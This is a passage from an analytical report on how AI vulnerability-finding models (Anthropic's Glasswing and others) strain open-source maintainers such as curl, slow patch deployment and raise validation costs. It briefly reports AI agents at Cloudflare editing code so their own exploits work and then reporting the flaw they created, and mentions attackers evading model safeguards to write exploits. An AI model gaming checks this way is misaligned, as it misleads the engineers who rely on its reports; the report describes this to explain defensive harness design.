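Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the larger number includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. It is the better measure of repair because users can install a fix even if the maintainers never replied. But outsiders can't check most of the flaws it counts, because the ledger names the affected project only after the disclosure window closes. Even the larger number is less than 2 percent of all candidates.

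Bruce Schneier objected to this secrecy in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He called it weird that almost none of the flaws had patches, suspected "something fishy about the data," and criticized Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic argues that publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would put users at risk.

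For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Changing one word of the report would change the hash, so when Anthropic eventually publishes the report, anyone can check that it hasn't changed since the finding was listed. The hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious, and more than 30,000 of the candidates aren't in the ledger.

Maintainers also rate the flaws as much less serious than the model does. Of the ledger entries both had rated by September, the model rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and maintainers 51.3 percent. The real gap may be wider, because Anthropic takes the maintainers' ratings mostly from published security advisories, and maintainers are less likely to write an advisory about a flaw they consider trivial. Because the model rates so many flaws as serious, its ratings give maintainers little help in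 deciding what to fix first.

Duplicate reports also add to maintainers' work. Anthropic said in October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but its November total for direct reports was 3,225. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings. By then, some maintainers had received more than one report of the same flaw from Anthropic.

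Garrity regards all this as evidence that the project has fallen short of the expectations set at its launch. Cornelißen agrees that maintainers are overloaded but thinks VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, interprets some of the numbers too harshly. Cornelißen has an interest too, as the operator of a small AI scanning service that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of those flaws, which Cornelißen attributes to checking each one before reporting it. The service averages eight reports per project and Anthropic about seven and a half, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates, although the age of the reports and the choice of projects might.

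### What the reports look like to curl

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and servers all use it, and its developers estimate that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *The 2026 curl team*, introduces the six people who assess its security reports. Membership of the team is unpaid, although companies that buy support contracts allow some of them, including the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, to work on curl full time.

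Early in 2026, the curl project stopped paying bug bounties because people kept sending AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. From about March, the reports became mostly accurate. This increased the workload, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to investigate a plausible claim. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), more than one report a day was arriving by May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every day on them. Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026 put the rate at about ten a day for a weekend and several days after it.

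In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. If each report takes four hours to assess, ten reports a day are full-time work for five people.

Delays also grow sharply as a team nears its limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where reports arrive at random, a team that can handle m reports a day and receives n takes an average of

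1/(m − n)

days to finish each one, counting the wait. A team that can handle 11 a day takes a sixth of a day per report if five arrive daily, one day if ten arrive, and ten days if 10.9 arrive. At 11 or more, the backlog grows without limit. A modest increase in reports can therefore turn a prompt project into a slow one, and serious flaws wait along with trivial ones unless someone sorts them first.

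#### Forty-five reports in one email

On October 8, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. It sends maintainers the model's reports without human review (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, connects the launch to Anthropic's shortage of reviewers. Maintainers get the findings sooner but have to check them themselves.

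curl joined at the end of October. On November 5 it received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts.

| The curl team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no real security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backward, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

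These results help explain how Anthropic can report that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real while maintainers complain that most aren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic's figure includes findings that others had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, the affected code is hard to reach. By a similarly generous standard, 41 of curl's 45 reports, or 91 percent, described a real problem. The curl team confirmed only 11 percent as vulnerabilities, so it had to assess nine reports for each one.

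curl may be an unusually hard case. Its code has had years of testing, other AI tools had already searched it, and the team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. When someone ran Mythos Preview on curl in May, the model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one, again of low severity. An average project that has never used such tools would probably get more serious findings, and would probably have fewer people to deal with them.

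### Why maintainers can't just skip the small ones

Many of the bugs that models find in curl involve strange combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use, so fixing them protects hardly anyone. But if curl refuses to issue a CVE entry for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another organization can issue one, which alarms curl's users anyway. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring all AI-written reports would be worse, because some describe flaws that endanger users.

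Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public. More than 90 percent of reports over the past few years have turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, gives survival as the reason for the change. Public reports let volunteers outside the team help assess flaws, write fixes and check them. They also give attackers a little more time to use a flaw before a fix is ready, which Stenberg calls unfortunate but unavoidable. A project without volunteers ready to help would take on that risk for little benefit.

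Releasing a fix can take longer than writing it. Many products depend on curl behaving exactly as it did before, and some stay on old versions for years. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the curl team would release a new version several weeks early, in October, because of a high-severity flaw, the first since 2023. The release came with 24 vulnerability announcements. According to Stenberg's weekly email of October 16, 2026, the fixes had to go out again as 55 separate patches to protect customers on three older versions.

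According to the same email, the current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections, will stop working on it in April 2027. Unless someone else takes over, a model that finds flaws in Mbed TLS after that may help only attackers.

Some groups that find flaws also help fix them. The security company Aisle used AI to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group has found, and its employees have written dozens of changes to curl's code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) has only praise for them. Providing skilled people to help costs Aisle far more than sending the findings alone.

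Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations and a new $35 million fund of credits for using Claude. The donations would pay for about 19 people for a year, at the salary Ablon and Bogart assumed plus the employer's other costs, while Anthropic has reported flaws in 680 projects. The credits have a higher face value, but they ease the bottleneck in checking and repairing flaws only if models can take over some of that work.

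### Companies that fix their own code

Businesses seem to fix flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Security, its tool for scanning and repairing a company's own code, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them between May and November.

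The comparison favors the companies. Anthropic didn't say how serious those 2,100 flaws were or how many others the customers had found and left unfixed, and a customer can start with the easiest ones. The number of companies doing the work is also unknown. But Anthropic's explanation for the difference is convincing. A company's engineers know the code, can run the scan when they have time to deal with the results, and don't have to negotiate disclosure with an outsider. They can also decide that a flaw doesn't matter without anyone disputing the decision.

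Software companies in Glasswing have reported similar gains. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the rate of false reports better than human testers'. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic is about as well placed to do this as anyone could be, because it has its own models and a staff of engineers.

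Commercial software contains a lot of open-source code, so a company that fixes its own code quickly may still have to wait for volunteers to fix the rest. It can patch the open-source code itself in the meantime, but then it has to either maintain that patch through every later update or submit it to the project, which gives the maintainers more to review.

### Patches written by AI

If models could also write reliable patches, software makers might be able to fix flaws as fast as models find them. The US military research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The finalists built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the flaws its organizers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches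 for 11. Each task, including the search and any repair, cost about $152 on average.

That price was already tiny compared with a specialist's pay, and the models are now much better. But the contest had a big advantage over real maintenance because the organizers knew where the planted flaws were and had prepared tests for the repairs.

In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and that researchers had reviewed every patch before sending it. Google's Chrome team now also uses AI to write patches.

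Three AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, reported problems that led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. This is good evidence that such tools improve a well-run project, but Stenberg doesn't say how many of the fixes the tools wrote. A few of the patches suggested in OSS Scanner's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a very long report and then write the fix. Two weeks after the reports arrived, the team still had 11 of the bugs to fix.

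#### How to check a patch

The first test of a patch is to run the proof of concept against the original program and the patched one. It should trigger the flaw only in the original. This test is easy to automate, but a patch can pass it by blocking that one proof of concept while leaving other routes to the same flaw open. PaperCut's early patches had this kind of weakness, and outside researchers soon found ways around them.

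Next, the maker runs the program's existing tests to see whether the patch has broken something else. In the hacking contest that Balassone and colleagues studied, AI defenders often fixed a flaw but stopped a service from working. Tests can catch such mistakes, but only if someone thought to test for them. People or other models then look for the original flaw elsewhere in the code, and a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it.

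Human review of patches written by a model is hard to give up, even after automated testing. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, 90 of them correct, and tests catch eight of the ten bad ones. If a maintainer then takes an hour to read each of the 92 patches that pass, finding the two bad ones takes 46 hours apiece, and the maintainer will be tempted to stop reading. That might be reasonable for a small internal tool, but in a library used on billions of devices, the two bad patches could do more harm than the 90 correct ones do good.

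Anthropic's Claude Security drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw, but a person on the customer's side has to approve it before it goes into the product. Maintainers outside such companies also receive patches that the submitters don't understand. AI-assisted contributions to curl have risen steeply and vary in quality, and the project now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

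### The load on the public catalog

Every published flaw also creates work for people who had no part in finding or fixing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. A security analyst who took one minute to decide whether each of August's disclosures mattered would need about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work.

Project Glasswing directly accounts for very little of this. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 CVE entries published in 2026 by early November, or about half a percent. People using other AI tools must account for more, but nobody has a reliable total because people don't have to say how they found a flaw.

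About two thirds of the flaws Anthropic has made public as CVE entries on its dashboard are memory errors. One likely reason is that a memory error often crashes the program, which gives the model a clear sign that it has found something. Years of fuzzing had presumably removed many such errors from curl, and a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities the curl team confirmed between January and mid-November 2026.

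Models also find serious mistakes in logic. Mythos Preview discovered that wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, would accept forged certificates, so a fake bank website could have looked genuine. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. One of the two was not a memory error either. It was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and let an outsider read a site's database without logging in.

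A large share of the new entries describe flaws that will never cause harm, but security teams still have to read them to find the few that will. Stricter standards like curl's would help, but so far they depend on the judgment of individual projects, which have to defend each refusal.

### When a rumor is enough

Private disclosure works only while outsiders don't know where to look, and they now need to know much less to find a flaw. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" has its models search for similar mistakes and for anything the fixes missed. Most of these researchers report what they find, but an attacker could run the same searches and report nothing.

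Even a rumor that a flaw exists can help someone searching with an AI agent. Someone who had paid for 1,000 runs and found nothing would sensibly give up, because there might be nothing to find, but a rumor would remove that doubt. It can also make the search cheaper by naming the faulty component. At the odds in Anthropic's OpenBSD search, being fairly sure of finding the worst flaw would cost about $60,000. If the named component made up a twentieth of the code, the search might cost only about $3,000.

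That calculation assumes that the chance of finding a flaw rises in proportion as the code to search shrinks, which will be roughly true at best. In the closest real case, PHP2Shell, word of the flaws leaked before the patches came out, and the first attempts to exploit them came four days before the patches. It isn't clear how much the leak revealed, so the case can't show that a rumor alone was enough to find the flaws. It does show that little of the planned secrecy was left by the time users could protect themselves.

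Someone else can also find a secret flaw independently. By September, Garrity had identified 18 entries in Anthropic's ledger for flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. At the rediscovery rates researchers estimated before AI, someone else had about a 1 to 5 percent chance of finding a flaw kept secret for 90 days. If agents raised that chance to, for illustration, 5 percent a week, it would be almost 50 percent over 90 days and about 20 percent over 30 days.

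This is an argument for shorter deadlines, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws in January 2027. A company with its own engineers can probably meet that deadline. A volunteer project with months of reports waiting might not have a fix before the details become public.

Advance warnings have become riskier too. Project Zero's early announcements leave out the technical details but name the product, so anyone with an AI agent knows where to search. In October, the curl project announced a high-severity flaw, without details, a week before releasing the fix. This gave companies that depend on curl time to prepare to update, but it also gave attackers a week to look for the flaw.

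## Whether organisations install fixes before attackers arrive

In 2025, organizations took a median of 43 days to finish patching a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, up from 32 days the year before. They fully patched 26 percent of those flaws, down from 38 percent. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) takes these figures from the yearly breach report by the US telecom company Verizon. The report covered about 13,000 organizations.

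AI models that find flaws had little to do with the decline. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data come from 2025, before the latest frontier models. Organizations were already falling behind on installing fixes when the number of published flaws began to rise steeply in 2026.

### From release to installation

A security team first has to learn that a patch exists and decide whether it matters. AI can help a good deal, because a model can read thousands of announcements a month and compare each one with the software the organization runs. This requires an accurate software inventory, which many organizations lack. Equifax relied on its employees to know the source and version of all software in each application. Murphy and Stone expect AI to build such inventories from system logs and network traffic, and think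 this could have revealed the application that Equifax missed. A model can also rule out flaws in features that the organization doesn't use.

The team then tests the patch on a copy of its own system. A model can write and run the tests, but someone has to build the copy, and some faults appear only when hundreds of people use the system at once. Scheduling the installation is harder to speed up. If the patch requires restarting the payroll system, the people who run payroll have to agree on a time.

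Most office computers can install a patch automatically, but only when they are switched on and connected. Afterwards, the team checks that the patch has taken effect everywhere. The team may also have to check whether someone broke in earlier, because a patch closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. AI can speed up both checks.

The figures below are invented, except for the first total, which matches Verizon's median. They assume that AI does four of the six steps in a tenth of the time.

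| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the patch | 2 | 0.2 |
| Finding affected systems | 5 | 0.5 |
| Testing | 10 | 1 |
| Waiting for agreed downtime | 20 | 20 |
| Installing | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 43 | 26.8 |

The total falls by only 38 percent because AI doesn't shorten the longest step. The organization could save ten days without AI by halving the wait for downtime.

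### What the installation figures measure

Verizon's figure of 43 days measures how long an organization takes to patch a flaw fully, which seems to mean on every affected computer. It is not the time by which half of all vulnerable computers are safe. The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, counts each flaw on each computer separately. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at nine days.

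Both figures can be right. Suppose an organization has n computers with the same flaw, and patches them at a constant rate that would cover half of them in nine days. The chance that it has patched all of them by day t is

(1 − 2^(−t/9))ⁿ

An organisation with 20 computers still has a 50% chance of having at least one unpatched on day 44. Equifax patched nearly everything within days but still had at least one unpatched computer.

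Qualys also tracked how quickly organizations patched flaws after CISA added them to its list. According to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, even organizations with strong programs had 60 to 70 percent of affected copies unpatched after a week. After 28 days, 35 percent of all affected copies were still unpatched, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million copies, had no prospect of being patched soon.

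CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence that attackers are using it, so any delay measured from the listing starts after the first attack. Organizations had patched just 12 percent of the copies before the listing.

Xiao and colleagues give timings for Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers in stages. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's enrolled computers, and it forces a restart on day 11. If a patch needs a restart to take effect, a computer that has received it may remain vulnerable until day 11.

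| Figure | When the clock starts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, median of 43 days | Detection of a flaw on CISA's list | Time for an organization to patch the flaw fully |
| Qualys, median of 9 days | Detection of the flaw | Time to close one flaw on one computer |
| Qualys, 35 percent after 28 days | CISA lists the flaw | Share of copies still open |
| Windows Autopatch, 7 days | Release of the patch | Time to offer it to 90 percent of enrolled computers |
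| Windows Autopatch, 11 days | Release of the patch | Time until a forced restart |

Over four years, security teams became faster at fixing flaws, but their workload grew more quickly. The number of instances of listed flaws in Qualys's data rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The share still unfixed after 28 days fell from about 45 to 35 percent, but the number rose from 31 million to 184 million. Some of the growth may reflect Qualys scanning more computers.

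The median organisation had only 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. One person could read 16 announcements in a morning, so most of the patching work must come from the number of computers and applications that each flaw affects.

Abbasi argues that hiring more people can't close the gap and that organizations need software that installs fixes without waiting for a person. Qualys sells products for managing and fixing flaws, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Verizon suggests more tentatively that the data may show a limit on any process that depends on human triage, maintenance windows and approvals. Browsers that update themselves avoid much of that process.

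### How faster exploits increase exposure

When attackers build exploits sooner, organisations that install patches as quickly as before become more exposed. If an organisation patches a constant fraction of its remaining vulnerable systems each day, and takes h days to patch half of them, the share still vulnerable t days after the patch comes out is 2^(−t/h). The table shows this share on the day an exploit arrives.

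| When the exploit arrives | Half patched in 43 days | Half patched in 9 days | Half patched in 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 59, as with WannaCry | 39% | 1% | Almost none |
| Day 7 | 89% | 58% | 20% |
| Day 1 | 98% | 93% | 79% |

When an exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 7, the share of systems at risk in the fastest-patching group of organizations rises from 20 to 79 percent. The slowest group is little affected, because 89 percent of its systems are still vulnerable on day 7. Exploits developed within hours therefore remove much of the advantage that well-run organizations got from patching within a week. Poorly run organizations had already lost most of their protection before AI, and have more to fear from an increase in the number of attackers.

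The share of systems still exposed when an exploit arrives depends only on the ratio of t, the time until the exploit arrives, to h, the time the organization takes to patch half its systems. If the exploit arrives on day 1 instead of day 59, an organization in the slowest group would have to patch 59 times as fast to keep its exposure at 39 percent, which means patching half its systems in about 17 hours.

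The 43-day column is only an illustration because it treats Verizon's median as the time needed to patch half of all systems. At that rate, 64 percent would still be unpatched after 28 days, whereas Qualys found 35 percent. Patching also slows over time, probably because organizations patch the easiest computers first. If 65 percent of copies are unpatched after a week and the rate never changes, only 18 percent should be unpatched after four weeks. The actual figure is about twice that, so an attacker who arrives a month late can still find many targets.

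### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances often have fixed maintenance windows or guarantees of constant operation. A factory that stops for maintenance once a year may have to wait until then to install a patch. If patches come out at random times, take T days to test and can be installed only in windows W days apart, the average delay between release and installation is T + W/2 days.

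If an office tests fixes for ten days and can install them only once a year, the average delay is about 192 days. Using AI to cut testing to one day reduces the delay to about 183 days. The same tool shortens the delay by a much larger share in an office that can install fixes every 30 days, from an average of 25 days to 16.

The owners of some devices can't install a fix until the manufacturer supplies one. Many devices run built-in software, called firmware, which manufacturers often lock so that only they can change it. After Heartbleed became public in 2014, companies could quickly upgrade their own web servers, but users of industrial control systems and network firewalls had to wait for the manufacturer to add the repaired component, rebuild the firmware, test it and release it. Murphy and Stone report that this took weeks, and never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.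 The owners of the firewalls exposed by PHP2Shell also had to wait for the manufacturer.

Hospitals have most of these problems at once. They run around the clock and depend on equipment whose manufacturers must approve changes. The 471-day average Song cited for hospitals is more than ten times Verizon's median, although the two figures measure different things.

Small organizations often have nobody whose job is to install updates. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because a shop with three laptops can get every Windows update automatically without a written policy. But the same shop may own a router or a refrigeration controller that nobody has updated since it was installed.

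Owners who can't patch a device can sometimes disconnect it from the internet or restrict who can reach it. This works well for a printer server, but less well for equipment that a supplier has to monitor remotely or that has to send results to a doctor.

### The argument about organizations that lag behind

Murphy and Stone expect many lagging organizations to spend more on security only after a serious breach, so these organizations may adopt better defensive technology years after it becomes available. Google, by contrast, can look for flaws in the software it uses and fix them before anyone attacks.

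Murphy and Stone argue that a company that delays security improvements because a breach may never come could struggle to hire help if one does, since other victims would be looking for the same specialists. Old systems also take years to replace. Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernize its security before its 2017 breach and had still missed several of its main goals. When a company waits, its customers bear much of the harm from a breach.

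Their argument assumes that AI keeps improving and that criminals can get models to write exploits, either by evading safeguards or by using models that have none. Both assumptions were open to dispute in 2025, but an attacker has since used AI agents to breach hundreds of organizations in the PaperCut campaign. The campaign also supports their claim that matching today's best practice will not be enough. It began three days after the first patch, so an organization that installed updates within two weeks could meet the standard in the UK survey and still have its server compromised.

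Murphy and Stone also assume that a shortage of skilled attackers protected these organizations. Criminals may instead have held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to maintain when there are more attackers, and that attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. In 2021, the criminals behind a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, said they hadn't intended to cause widespread shortages.

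Their expectation that AI will make attackers harder to identify has less support so far, since the PaperCut attacker left so many traces.

The argument also understates delays in producing fixes. In 2025, Murphy and Stone wrote that the speed of producing fixes wasn't limiting security for most systems, and cited Project Zero's figure that makers fixed 96.9 percent of reported flaws before its deadline. The backlog of open-source reports in 2026 shows that slow fixes now limit security for many volunteer projects. Their users may wait a long time for a patch, then take a long time to install it.

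Lagging organisations will still get some benefit without effort, because better code from large software makers eventually reaches them. The tools that would help most inside a company are harder to spread. A code scanner can work for thousands of customers who use the same few programming languages, but Murphy and Stone point out that each company has to fit inventory and network monitoring tools to its own systems.

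### When a patch does the damage

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed what Microsoft estimated were 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in a little over an hour. The update changed the software's detection rules rather than fixing a vulnerability, but it shows how much harm an automatic update can do when it goes to all customers at once.

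An organization can weigh the risk of a faulty patch against the risk of waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100,000 outage, and a week of testing would prevent it. Skipping the test costs $2,000 on average. If the unpatched flaw gives attackers a 0.01 percent chance per day of a break-in that costs $2 million, a week's delay costs about $1,400 on average, so testing first is slightly better.

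If cheap AI agents raise the daily chance to 0.1 percent, the delay costs about $14,000 and the organization should install the patch immediately. If AI also shortens the testing to one day, the delay costs about $2,000, and the two choices cost the same again. For a hospital where a failed system would cost $5 million, skipping the test costs $100,000 on average. The hospital should therefore test the patch first, even if that takes a week, and restrict access to the system in the meantime.

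Staged releases reduce the harm from a bad patch. If a software maker sends an update to 1 percent of computers and stops when they crash, it spares the other 99 percent. But those computers remain open to attack while they wait, and a two-day trial will miss a fault that appears only after a week. Windows Autopatch stages updates over the first seven days after release.

Hurried patches can also fail to fix the flaw, as PaperCut's early ones did. Customers then have to spend more time installing each replacement, which may itself break something.

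### Shorter release cycles

Software makers can remove some delays without asking their customers to work faster. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mozilla switched from monthly to roughly weekly releases of the small Firefox updates that come between major versions. A fix that is ready at a random time waits an average of 15 days for a monthly release and three and a half for a weekly one. The shorter wait is especially valuable in open-source software, where attackers may be able to read the fix before it is released.

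Microsoft still releases most patches on the second Tuesday of each month. It sends out the most urgent ones separately, and some as hotpatches, which take effect without a restart. In the earlier example, a hotpatch can remove the wait for downtime, which AI couldn't shorten. The total would then fall from 43 days to 23, or to about seven with AI.

More frequent releases require almost no extra work from people whose browsers update themselves. But a company that spends four hours testing each release would go from 48 hours of testing a year to 208 if its supplier moved from monthly to weekly updates. It might skip some updates, which would undo part of the benefit. Suppliers can help these customers by separating security fixes from new features, so that each update changes less.

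### Official deadlines in the United States

CISA gave AI as one reason for its June 2026 patching order, since attackers may now need less time to exploit a flaw once its patch is released. The order's shortest limit is three days. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists the others as 14 days, 60 days and the next scheduled upgrade, depending on the risk. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, 180 days after June 10, to start meeting these limits.

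The longer limits are meant to free up time for urgent cases. At one large agency CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up more often than that. He also doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them yet.

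The installation figures support that doubt. Organisations with strong patching programs fix only 30 to 40 percent of the affected copies in a week. To patch 99 percent of its systems within three days, an agency that patches a constant share of the remaining systems each hour would have to patch half of them in about the first 11 hours.

Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports that agencies may disable the vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of patching it. This partly answers Wiley's criticism that the limit assumes a usable fix exists, but it doesn't help an agency that can't do without the system.

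Such deadlines can also come too late. CISA's deadline for the PHP flaws that DiMolfetta reported was October 29, eight days after the patches came out and four days after the attack that Dream observed. An agency could have installed the patches in the four days before that attack, but the deadline did not require it to.

### British advice

The UK has relied more on advice and certification. In May 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that a wave of patches was coming as AI exposes weaknesses that organizations have put off fixing for years. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* calls this backlog "technical debt" and attributes it to choosing short-term gains over resilient products.

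According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations to install updates by default, automatically and without restarts where they can, and to immediately patch critical flaws that attackers are already using. It makes an exception for safety-critical systems, where a bad update might injure someone. It also tells organizations to replace technology that no longer receives updates or bring it back into support, especially if outsiders can reach it.

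Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certification scheme, allows 14 days to install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws. Ashley Adkins wrote in December in *How quickly should you install security updates?* that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. A business could therefore meet the scheme's deadline and still patch those systems far later than the NCSC advises.

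In November, three UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England, warned that AI is reducing the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. The practices they published are not binding, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Banks that already patch quickly may use the practices to improve further, but slower banks gain little new reason to spend money before an attack.

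## How security teams are changing what they spend on

Comcast, the US cable and internet company, has tested frontier models on its own systems for about a year. In field notes from August 2026, quoted in OODA Loop's *How Frontier AI Is Changing the Economics of Cybersecurity*, Comcast says that finding flaws scaled more easily than confirming which findings were real and serious, and that "validation became the new constraint." The tests used several models and covered more than 225 million lines of code, according to RSAC's *Rethinking Cyber Risk in the Age of Frontier AI* (2026).

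Okta, whose software handles logins for other companies, had a similar experience when it ran two frontier models over hundreds of code repositories. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels, 2026) reports that Okta's engineers needed many weeks to confirm, reproduce and report the flaws. The models regularly rated findings too highly, for example by assuming that outsiders could reach code over the internet when they couldn't. Okta also added to the work by searching the same code in four different ways, which produced many duplicates. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, got hundreds of findings from a few weeks of scanning its own code and also warns that confirming them can become a bottleneck.

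### How many people it takes to check findings

Suppose a model produces 500 findings a week and each takes three hours to confirm. That is 1,500 hours of work, so a company needs about 38 people working 40 hours a week. If each finding takes 20 minutes, the company needs about four people.

When findings arrive faster than the team can check them, the backlog after t weeks is

B + (a − c)t

where B is the backlog at the start, a is the number of findings that arrive each week and c is the number the team can check. Ten people who spend three hours on each finding can check about 133 a week. With 500 arriving, the backlog grows by 367 a week. After ten weeks, a new finding waits about 27 weeks for its turn. If cheaper scanning doubles the arrivals to 1,000, the team still checks only 133 a week, and the wait after ten weeks is 65 weeks.

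Cheaper discovery therefore makes matters worse for a team that checks findings in order. A team that can quickly pick out the serious findings gains from a longer list because it can use its 133 checks on better candidates, although picking them out is itself a form of checking.

Suppose a team has a fixed budget M, and each finding costs s to produce and k to check. If the team scans only as much as it can check, it can produce and check M/(s + k) findings. At the salary Ablon and Bogart assumed, three hours of an expert's time cost about $300 and 20 minutes about $34. For s, this example uses an invented figure of $50.

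| Illustrative case, budget of $1 million | Cost to find | Cost to check | Findings checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $300 | About 2,900 |
| Finding becomes ten times cheaper | $5 | $300 | About 3,300 |
| Checking drops to 20 minutes | $50 | $34 | About 11,900 |

Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* argues that many organizations, when budgeting, count only what they pay for the model and forget the experienced engineers who have to confirm its findings. Tenable concludes that companies should use frontier models for selected, valuable targets rather than for daily scanning. It sells scanning products, so it has a financial interest in that advice.

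### Automating the checks

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how much software can reduce this work, with totals up to June.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the searching agents | 20,799 |
| Survived a first round of automated checks | 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another system | 13,841 |
| Duplicates removed | 5,442 |
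| Removed as low risk or filed against the wrong code | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineers | 7,245 |

Before one of Cloudflare's agents can report a flaw, it must state who the attacker would be and what boundary the flaw would let them cross. It must also supply a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code, because agents sometimes edit the code to make their own exploits work, then report the flaw they created. Ordinary software checks that the files the agent cites exist, and a second agent, which can't report flaws of its own, tries to disprove the finding. A different model then looks for duplicates and judges whether the flaw matters in Cloudflare's live systems.

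Checking the remaining 7,245 findings would take ten people about a year at three hours per finding, or one person a little over a year at 20 minutes per finding. Cloudflare's engineers should be closer to 20 minutes, because every finding reaches them with a working test and a proposed fix.

The next delay is in reviewing and releasing the fixes. Cloudflare says its system takes about 14 hours to find roughly 80 bugs in a typical program of about 30,000 lines and propose a fix for each. A person has to approve every fix. The ten or so most urgent fixes reach live systems within five days, and the rest take 15 to 20 days.

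CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* claims that the security vendor's harness cut the share of false findings from nearly 80 percent to about 20 percent. If 100 of a team's 500 weekly findings are real and the harness keeps all 100, the team would have 125 findings to check each week and would need nine or ten people instead of 38.

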